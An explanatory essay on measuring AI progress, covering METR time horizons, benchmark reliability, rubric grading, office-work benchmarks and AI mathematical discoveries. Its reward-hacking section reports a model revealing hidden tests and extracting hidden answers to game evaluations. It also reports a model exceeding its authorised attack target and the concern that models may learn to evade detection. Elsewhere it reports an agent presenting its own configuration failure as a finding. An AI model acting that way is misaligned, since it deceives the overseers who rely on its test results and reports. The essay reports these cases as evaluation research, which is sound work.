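The best-known evidence of progress on checkable work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and uses the successful attempts to work out a typical time for each task. An agent tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes people.

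In simplified form, the chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is

1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 1, the agent has a 50% chance on an 8-hour task and an 80% chance on a 2-hour task. An employer who needs the agent to succeed four times out of five should therefore think of it as a 2-hour agent.

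An 8-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 8 hours, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks varies widely. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

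The human completion times also come from people new to the project. A regular employee might finish much sooner, so an 8-hour horizon may cover less than a day of that employee's work.

By early 2026, the test had too few long tasks to measure the newest models well. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The Decoder reported that Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, but that only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

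METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff found none of the designs useful. Such results provide the comparison missing from Wei's record of benchmarks. They support the prediction, although tasks that need judgement may also be harder in other ways.

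The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could more than double the horizons or cut them by more than half.

Equal multiples of a time horizon don't represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

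Horizons look much shorter on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's scale with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the most advanced models at the start of September 2026, Naam's METR-based estimate is 26.7 hours, while the company figures work out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

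Naam's long estimates come from converting scores on Epoch AI's general index of ability into task lengths, not from METR's measurements. Some of the tasks that employees gave to AI may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. These problems could explain part of the difference. But METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when graders judge the work as a whole, so the horizon is probably considerably shorter in real offices.

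### Code that passes its tests but still gets rejected

Human code review reveals part of the difference between tests and real work. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark takes real problems from open-source projects and checks the solutions with automated tests.

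The maintainers did not know which changes came from AI. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and they accepted only 68% of these. To correct for the maintainers' strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests.

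They rejected some for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others had real faults that the tests had missed: they broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the original problem. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Today's models would probably do better, especially if they could revise their work.

The study also suggests that the amount of code on the internet doesn't fully explain AI's success in software. Public projects are full of code that maintainers accepted, so if plentiful examples were the whole explanation, models should have learned good style along with correct behaviour. Their weakness at style suggests that automatic checks made a difference. But the checks can't explain everything, since METR found that the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, which the tests did not measure.

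Automated tests can also fail good work. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Some tests required details missing from the instructions, while others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. OpenAI withdrew its advice to use the benchmark.

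### Do developers finish sooner?

A better measure of AI's usefulness is whether programmers get their work done faster. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (uncertainty range 2% to 39%).

Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI now reduced task time by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the original trial and by 4% for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero, so neither result alone shows that AI helped.

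The true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for fear of being randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore tended to miss the tasks on which AI helps most. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

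METR (2026) concluded in its February progress report that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. The early slowdown is therefore poor evidence about current models.

Anthropic's figure of over 90% does not settle the question either, because it measures code, and a program can get longer without doing more. The company's engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work, so people can still do much of the job even if Claude writes nearly all the code. Their work includes judging much of what automated tests miss, such as whether a change fits the rest of the program and whether anyone needs it.

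### Passing the check without doing the job

Training a model against checks can also lead to reward hacking, in which the model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. For example, a model could write a version of the working-days function that contains only a list of the 12 dates in the tests and their answers. This version would pass every test and fail on any other date, but training would reinforce it just as strongly as a correct solution.

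A capable model may find tests that developers have hidden. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In some attempts, the model slipped code into its interim submissions to reveal hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated.

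| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the test can measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The case also shows that how hard a check is to fool depends on the model's abilities. Hidden tests may be secure against a model that can only write simple functions, but not against one that is good at finding flaws in software. As models improve, developers need better checks to keep the reward as accurate as before.

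Developers can reduce cheating of the kinds they test for. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible security tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in public, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. METR cautions that if future models show far fewer such problems, they may have learned to avoid detection.

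### Rubrics where there are no tests

Most office work has no unit tests. A law firm might want a model to write better contract summaries, but a contract has no single correct summary. Developers can instead write a rubric with ten requirements, such as naming the parties, giving the notice period and explaining the penalty for late payment. Another AI model grades each summary against the rubric. A summary that meets seven requirements gets a reward of 0.7, so the model being trained can learn from partial success.

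Training can be more effective when developers combine rubrics with automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a study in which using automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either method alone.

*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that open-ended questions lead to vague rubrics. Just narrowing the question can introduce invented references that no model can verify, so every answer fails and the model learns nothing. The paper's method instead rewrites the question as a concrete scenario. "Should a small firm lease or buy its vans?" might become a question about a bakery with three vans, a fixed budget and a stated mileage. The scenario is easier to grade, but someone has already decided which facts matter, which is often the hard part of giving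 advice.

It is less clear whether the training helps on other tasks. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small experiment that used 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-selected requirements. On a separate instruction-following test, the model did at least as well as before training on eight of nine kinds of instruction, but the overall gain was small enough to be due to chance.

A higher rubric score may not mean better answers, even to the same kind of question. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained on medical and scientific questions with a weak AI grader made large gains that stronger graders did not confirm. The weak grader gave full credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement, or for points that an answer only implied.

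Stronger graders reduced this problem, but they could not make up for a rubric that left out important faults. They preferred the trained model when they followed the rubric, while judges who compared the answers without a rubric preferred the model as it was before the training. The trained model's answers covered more of the listed points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

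*Open Rubric System* (2026) proposes comparing two answers directly, using criteria adapted to that pair. This might catch faults that a fixed list would miss, though the grader still has to recognise them. With a fixed list, the law firm could give a summary credit for explaining the late-payment penalty and overlook an invented clause on the next page, because nobody had thought to list "does not make up clauses" as a requirement.

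## Open-ended tasks and the choice of goals

Rubrics miss things because, for much office work, nobody can list in advance everything that makes a result good. People often call such work "open-ended", but they also use the word for work that is merely long, has an incomplete brief or includes deciding what to aim for. AI can be good at one of these and bad at another.

### Long, underspecified, open-ended and goal-setting work

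A task is long if it takes many hours or many steps. It is underspecified if the instructions leave out information the worker needs and could find out. It is open-ended if many results would be acceptable and nobody can fully state the criteria in advance. Goal-setting means choosing what to pursue, rather than how to achieve it.

| Feature | A task with only this feature | What would help |
|---|---|---|
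| Long | Copying 5,000 addresses from scanned forms into a database | Spot checks along the way |
| Underspecified | Emailing "the contract" to "Maria", when there are two Marias and three drafts | A question to the sender |
| Open-ended | Writing a slogan for a bakery whose owner has explained everything they want | Examples, and comments on drafts |
| Goal-setting | Choosing which of two fully planned experiments to run this week | Knowing what the research is for |

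The addresses could take weeks and the email takes a minute, but each address has one correct form, and the email has one correct version, which the sender knows. The bakery owner has nothing more to tell the copywriter and will recognise a good slogan only when they see it. The researcher has all the details of just two options and must decide which result is more worth having.

Agents also fail at tasks with none of these difficulties. In Epoch AI's early-2026 trial, one task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and to Epoch's website. This takes a staff member about two hours and requires almost no judgement. Claude's browser extension struggled to copy and paste the text. ChatGPT's Atlas browser copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. Both agents failed because they were bad at operating a computer. Newer models are much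 better at this, so the failures are little evidence about open-ended work.

### A spoiled experiment, a cluttered chart and a missed deadline

Epoch's larger test in October 2026 provides better evidence. For one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and had to set a token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce. Hong and colleagues report that Astra set the budget too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

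A mistake like this can change an experiment's conclusion. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly when it has room to finish. If 22% of its runs end early and count as wrong, its score falls to about 70%. A model that reasons longer would have more runs end early, and might rank below a weaker model that answers briefly.

Astra had the evidence it needed, because a missing answer looks different from a wrong one. It still failed to notice that its own settings might be the cause. A programmer could easily write an automatic check for runs that hit the limit, but someone would first have to think of it, which is much of what noticing a problem involves in open-ended work.

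Claude Fable 5.1 had trouble with taste, meaning the judgment of what to include and what to leave out. Epoch asked it to design a graphic and gave it many examples of the house style. Fable put so much information into its chart that the point was hard to see, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. Fable probably had the technical skill, since it usually draws an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt. But the examples didn't state how much to leave out, so Fable had to infer that from them.

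Mollick had a similar experience with the newer Fable 5.2, which built a website based on a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, a fifteen-week course with tests. After Mollick complained, Fable made a childish game about ringing bells. It fixed each problem within minutes after Mollick pointed it out, but did not find any of them itself.

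In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, a homeowner called Anna had moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. OpenAI's Astra correctly answered that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It did not mention the deadline at the end of August 2027, after which she would no longer meet the requirement.

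The rule requires the owner to have lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. If Anna sells in January 2027, the five years begin in January 2022, and she can count more than two and a half years, from then until August 2024. If the sale slips to September 2027, the five years begin in September 2022, and she can count slightly less than two. Sales do fall through, so a seller who knew about the deadline would have a good reason to choose October.

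Astra never mentioned the deadline in five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus mentioned it in all five of its attempts. Astra had the facts and applied the rule correctly to the two dates, but it didn't take the initiative to tell Anna something useful that she hadn't asked about. Opus's results show that this is a weakness of Astra rather than of AI in general. But Opus made a different mistake in another task from the same test, where it told a separating couple that they were not legally married and based its advice about their retirement accounts on that unverified assumption.

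### Short requests and full folders

The tax test belongs to a family of benchmarks from Surge AI, a company that sells training data and expert services to AI developers. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes the original version, which has 50 healthcare tasks and 80 finance tasks. Professionals wrote the tasks and estimated that a person would need an average of 13.6 hours for each healthcare task and 16.6 hours for each finance task.

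The requests resemble messages from a busy colleague. They average 49 words in healthcare and 81 in finance, compared with 337 in the public part of GDPval. One just asks for "a brief document" about a case for the next "M&M", a hospital's morbidity and mortality meeting. The agent gets about 20 files per task in healthcare and 26 in finance, whereas GDPval usually supplies one or none. Some files are irrelevant or out of date, and some contradict each other. The chart in a nursing task, for example, includes records of fire drills.

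In one finance task, a fund's staff ask whether there is any reason not to send a new client its first reports. Someone has entered a share price of 261.2 South African cents as 261.2 rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. A screenshot in the files gives the currency as "ZAr" (cents), but the price table typed into an email gives it as "ZAR" (rand).

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing errors in the reports, worth a net $132,000, and recommended holding the reports back. It then stated that there were no other problems. The recommendation was right, but the staff would probably have corrected the two small errors and sent out reports that were still wrong by $25.7 million.

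In a healthcare task, a clinician asks for help interpreting lab results before sending a patient home with a steroid for Bell's palsy, a form of facial paralysis. The chart also mentions neck pain and slightly slurred speech, which could mean a torn artery. Sol considered this possibility but deferred to the clinician, reasoning, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary", and approved the discharge. A Grok model given the same records recommended an emergency evaluation.

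Agents can also do careful calculations with the wrong numbers. When Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max was asked whether a company should print its own cheques or pay another firm to do it, it counted electronic payments as cheques. It used 2,838 cheques for 2025 when the company had printed 138, and recommended the more expensive option. Finley and colleagues picked these cases from failed attempts, so the cases illustrate how agents fail but not how often.

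An AI judge scores each attempt by opening the agent's files, recalculating figures where necessary and checking each result against a rubric of typically about 50 requirements. An attempt passes only if it meets all of them. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led a field of 30 model configurations, passing about a quarter of its attempts.

| Requirements met | Opus 5.5, healthcare | Opus 5.5, finance |
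|---|---|---|
| All | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| All, or all but one | 37.8% | 32.9% |
| At least 90% | 62.4% | 58.3% |

GPT-6 Astra came second, with 11.6% in healthcare and 21.5% in finance. The median configuration passed 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance. An older Claude model judged the work and may favour Claude's, although many requirements concern definite facts and figures, which leave less room for bias.

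Under this strict standard, an agent can meet nearly every requirement in each attempt and still fail most attempts. But a looser standard can let serious mistakes through, because every requirement counts equally. In the fund task, an agent could find the $25.7 million error, advise releasing the reports before anyone had corrected it, and still meet 95% of the requirements.

Scores on the tax test are lower still, even though an attempt needs to meet only 95% of the requirements to pass. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 10.8%, followed by Fable 5.1 with 9.6% and Opus 5.5 with 9.2%. If each model had five attempts at all 50 tasks, Sonnet 5.5 passed 27 times and Opus 5.5 23 times, so the order could easily be due to chance.

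Most of these tasks are long and underspecified, but only partly open-ended. Reviewers checked that the files contain enough information to solve each task, and the experts could write down what a good result must include. The agent also doesn't choose the goal, since a colleague or client wants a particular memo or tax return. Agents score low mainly because they struggle to work out what a short request requires.

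### When an agent should ask

A colleague who got one of these requests might reply with a question. In general, a question is worth asking if

*p* × *L* > *q*

where *p* is the chance of guessing wrong, *L* is the cost of a wrong guess and *q* is the cost of the question. Suppose an agent has to email the contract to one of the two Marias, with a 30% chance of choosing the wrong one. If the mistake takes 20 minutes to sort out, guessing costs 6 minutes on average, and a question that takes the sender one minute is worth it. If the chance is only 2%, guessing costs 24 seconds on average, and the agent should just send the email. If the contract is confidential, the cost of a mistake is much higher and even a slight doubt justifies asking.

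An agent that underestimates its chance of being wrong will therefore ask for clarification too rarely. DAYJOB cannot measure this, because its instructions tell agents to give their best answer without asking. Finley and colleagues describe a related OpenAI finding on GDPval, where GPT-5 did worse when its instructions left out where to find the data and how to approach the task. This confirms that fuller instructions help, but it does not show whether the model would have asked for the missing details.

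Anthropic's figures on Claude Code have a different limitation. They show that on complex tasks the agent paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it, but they don't measure whether it asked the right questions. An agent could ask many questions about details such as file names without ever asking what the program is for.

An agent that is allowed to ask questions still has to realise that it's missing something. In the fund task, the useful question was whether the price was in rand or cents, and an agent would think of it only after noticing the small "r" or the suspiciously large holding. Astra needed no further information to warn Anna about her deadline.

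### Would a new hire have done better?

These failures may be due to poor instructions. Epoch could have told Fable to put fewer things on the chart, and Anna could have asked how long she had to sell. Mollick wonders whether the course website was dull because of a weakness in the AI, a difference in taste or a failure to explain what he wanted. A fair test is whether a competent new employee with the same brief would have done better.

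Some of the tests come close to this by giving several workers the same brief. Opus found Anna's deadline all five times using the same request and records as Astra, and the Grok model questioned the Bell's palsy diagnosis that Sol accepted, so the brief was good enough in both cases. A new hire with research training would probably also have looked into why a fifth of the runs in Astra's experiment came back empty, and no manager would think to warn them that an unfinished answer isn't the same as a wrong one.

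The objection is stronger for the chart. The comparison was with Epoch's own designer, who presumably knew the organisation's taste from experience. A designer in their first week, with only the examples to go on, might also have put too much on the chart, but would then have heard what was wrong and improved.

It is less clear how well AI improves with feedback. In Epoch's early-2026 trial, a researcher asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article about a survey of AI forecasts, then gave it about forty comments over two rounds. Claude added the missing graphs and links, but new problems appeared, and the writing remained stilted and often inaccurate. The researcher preferred to start from scratch. Nine months later, Fable 5.2 fixed each problem Mollick raised in minutes. The tasks were different and Mollick may have been easier to please, but newer models are probably better at using feedback.

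A detailed brief does not remove the problem. *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (Hughes and Alexander, 2026) tested seven models on a university assignment to analyse a public dataset from the City of Toronto and write a short paper about it. The models received extensive instructions and an example. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 85% and GPT-5.2 averaged 82%, close to the 80% boundary between a B+ and an A- for undergraduates.

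Opus 4.6 scored 98% for writing tests of the data but only 70% for the abstract, which must convey a paper's main points in a few sentences. Hughes and Alexander found that the models' weaker sections communicated little, though they were not badly written. Each model produced only five projects, and another Claude model did most of the grading, so small differences mean little. Still, the models were better at following a template than at deciding what was worth saying, even with good instructions.

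Tests without human scores may also make AI look worse than it is. Finley and colleagues do not report how often professionals would pass DAYJOB. A capable new accountant might easily miss one of 50 requirements, especially if they couldn't ask questions. METR's open-source maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written code changes they reviewed. If professionals passed half of the DAYJOB tasks, Opus 5.5, which scored 24% or 25%, would succeed about half as often as they do.

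Poor instructions and strict grading therefore probably explain part of the low scores, but they do not explain why Astra misread its own experiment or said nothing about Anna's deadline.

### Asking an AI to start a business

A more detailed brief can't make up for an agent's weakness at choosing goals, because writing the brief is part of the work. For example, Mollick told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes a month of his time.

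Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service for people who sell equipment to local governments. The service would tell them which park and water projects were being planned, before the governments invited bids. Fable read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues, compiled records of what cities already owned and what they had paid, and wrote a marketing plan. It estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced this work at the end of a semester.

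Fable asked for permission before writing to local governments for more records. Mollick then told it to produce only a demonstration, because he was concerned that the business would charge customers for something of poor quality. Some of the infrastructure that Fable had assumed would be easy to set up was not yet in place. It was also unclear how well the AI would handle sales and marketing.

The trial is therefore evidence that AI can choose and plan a plausible business, but not that it can run one. Mollick suspects that a person could make a real attempt at this business in a few hours a week. At three hours a week, that would be 156 hours a year, compared with the 4 hours Mollick had offered.

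Mollick had already decided that the aim was to make money, how much was enough and how much effort to spend. Fable chose only an intermediate goal, the business that would serve that aim. Its choice is also hard to check. An expert can read a plan in an hour, but finding out whether customers want the service takes months, so a developer can't easily train a model on thousands of real attempts.

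### Choosing what to research

Researchers also choose goals within a larger aim and decide when to give one up. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do this, using two AI papers that were not yet public. Each paper's authors wrote down its main research questions, and agents had six days, computing power and thousands of dollars of AI credits to answer them. The authors then reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both.

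The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon rejected these ideas on the basis of poor or artificial data and dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day. After that, neither agent fundamentally changed its approach. When AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the experts later found, the agents mostly added caveats to their existing results. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their AI credits unspent.

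So the agents gave up too early on good ideas and held on too long to bad ones. Better instructions might not have helped, because the agents also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to get a review and how long the paper could be. Hong and colleagues saw a similar pattern at Epoch, where AI could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

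Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them are known for their position in the debate about AI improving itself, and that they disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or simply got stuck.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks that AI researchers do, grouped into six categories. It is named after O\*NET, the US database of occupations, which describes research work too generally for this purpose. Epoch rates each task from 0 to 5 for how much current AI automates it. At 2, AI assists while a person does most of the work. At 3, AI does large parts under close direction. At 4, AI leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the result. At 5,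 AI works with little or no human involvement.

Epoch made the list especially detailed where work depends on taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how well AI does this. The ratings are the staff's own judgements. Averaging them could also be misleading, because AI could automate fifty routine tasks while people still make the few decisions that determine what everyone else works on.

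Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the company's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. The rise is very fast even if those ratings are generous.

But if "led" means roughly what it does on Epoch's scale, someone still decided what Claude should do, so the share could rise to 100% while people chose every research question. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates research from engineering, which includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. A figure that combines the two could rise mainly because Claude does more of the engineering.

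The 26% also excludes Claude's help with work that people lead. If the figure is a share of working time, and Claude's part took no time while the rest took as long as before, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). An outside assessment suggests a larger effect. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, and would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

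That estimate measures progress on well-specified tasks, not whether the models are getting better at choosing goals. It is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

People disagree about how much AI's weakness at choosing goals will slow AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's findings as showing no obvious obstacle to AI that improves itself with less and less human help, perhaps within a year. Kirgis and colleagues expect faster progress on narrow tasks, such as making models more efficient, but doubt that the speedup will extend to research as a whole because, they argue, the slowest part of the process limits the rest.

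Suppose AI does 80% of the work a hundred times as fast, and people do the other 20% at their usual speed. The whole process is then only about five times as fast, and speeding up the automated part further makes almost no difference. But some kinds of progress at AI companies may not need much human judgement. If a company can test thousands of ideas with little time and computing power, it can find a good one without knowing in advance which to choose. That works for making a model run faster, which a computer can measure in minutes, but not for ideas that each take a month and a large share of the company's chips to test.

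## Novel insight: what AI has discovered and what it has not shown

In June 2026, the UK Government Office for Science expected AI to remain weak at novel insight in 2030 if progress slowed. Five months later, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The general claim that AI cannot produce novel insight is false, though some narrower claims may still be true, depending on what "novel" means.

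### Kinds of novelty

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes "psychological" creativity, which produces ideas that are new to the person who has them, from "historical" creativity, which produces ideas that nobody has had before. A child who discovers that adding consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, always gives a square (1 + 3 + 5 = 9) shows psychological creativity, although the ancient Greeks knew this.

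Boden also describes three ways of reaching a new idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas, as when physicists compared the atom to a solar system. Exploratory creativity finds something new within accepted rules, such as another proof of Pythagoras's theorem from Euclid's axioms. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that previously made no sense. For example, when nineteenth-century mathematicians dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, they found geometries in which the angles of a triangle don't add up to 180 degrees.

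Having an idea is also different from recognising that it is good. A program that printed every possible string of letters would eventually print a proof of every provable theorem, but someone would have to find the proofs among the gibberish. A computer can do part of this work by checking whether a proof is correct, but it can't check in the same way whether the theorem was worth proving.

### The case against AI insight

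The usual argument has three premises:

1. An AI model learns from work that people have already done.
2. It can therefore only repeat or recombine that work.
3. Repeating or recombining existing work cannot produce an insight that is new to the world.

Until recently, the conclusion fitted the evidence fairly well. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers what made their work hard to automate, and the obstacles they named included novelty. One said that "most things an AI has done, some human has done".

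The first discoveries were modest. In 2025, mathematicians tried Google's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solutions to 23 and matched them on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). One of the mathematicians thought an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

Three results from November 2026 are much harder to dismiss.

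| Result | When people posed the problem | Who or what found the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude |
| The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 | Late 1960s | An unreleased OpenAI model |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | About 2009 | A startup's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model |

All three are new to the world, so at least one premise must be false. The first premise is broadly true, although training by trial and automatic checking also teaches a model things that nobody wrote down. The problem is that "recombine" is ambiguous. If it means any new arrangement of known ideas and rules, the second premise is true but the third is false, because most new mathematics is a recombination in this sense. If it means only obvious combinations of published results, the third premise is more plausible but the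 second is false.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture shows how much a recombination can achieve. It asks whether a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer. The chance that the quantum computer answers "yes" is a polynomial in the bits of the data, and the conjecture concerns each bit's influence on that polynomial. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence, gives a small example with four bits:

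*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

A bit's influence is the change in *f* when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping *x*₄ always changes *f* by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping *x*₁ changes *f* by 0.2, but only when *x*₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02.

The theorem guarantees that if the value of such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has substantial influence on it, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer can read that bit, find the next influential one and continue until the quantum computer's answer is nearly certain. On all but a small fraction of inputs, it therefore doesn't need exponentially more looks than the quantum computer.

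PSI's system had a complete proof on the third day of its run. The proof builds on ideas from several mathematicians, and four experts who studied it told PSI that it brings everything together "in a rather magical way". In Boden's terms, this is combinational creativity. Nobody had found a proof in 17 years of trying, though Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, thinks people would very likely have found one eventually. He may be right, but the same is true of most human discoveries.

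The matrix multiplication result shows that a model can do more than repeat what experts believe. Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 tables of numbers by the school method takes about a trillion (10,000³) multiplications. Lowering the exponent from 3 to 9/4 reduces this to roughly a billion, ignoring constant factors. OpenAI released a method with this exponent in October, and three weeks later the computer scientist Amir Shpilka published an explanation of it with an explicit algorithm.

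In November, OpenAI's model proved that no method can have a lower exponent. Many experts had been confident that the true exponent was 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had doubted this but expected that proving any exponent above 2 would be almost as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the central open problem of computer science.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

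Someone who accepts that these results are new might still credit the insight to the people involved. The work on the Riemann hypothesis supports this view best, because an expert guided much of it.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below a number *x*. When *x* is 10²⁰, there are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most about 18 billion, less than one part in 100 million. The size of the error depends on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Riemann proposed that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line, where their real part is 1/2. A zero with a real part of 0.6 would make the error vary by about *x*^0.6 instead of *x*^0.5, or 100 times as much when *x* is 10²⁰.

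*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into three steps. The first shows that in certain long stretches of numbers, as far out as one likes, a weighted sum over the primes never exceeds its expected value by much more than *x*^0.5. The second shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would make the sum exceed this bound somewhere in such a stretch, which rules out zeros to the right. The third rules out zeros to the left, because a known symmetry pairs each of them with one on the right.

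The second and third steps use well-understood methods, and the new idea is in the first. Alpöge describes this idea as a descendant of an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a version of the problem with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial is zero at the same point. Higher multiplicity puts a tighter limit on how many zeros a polynomial can have. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, but at most 10 if each has multiplicity ten.

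Mathematicians normally detect multiplicity with derivatives, which have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The proof imitates derivatives with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift corresponds to one more degree of multiplicity. Claude suggested a chain of about √*x* lifts, so larger numbers need a longer chain. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge expects this detail to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

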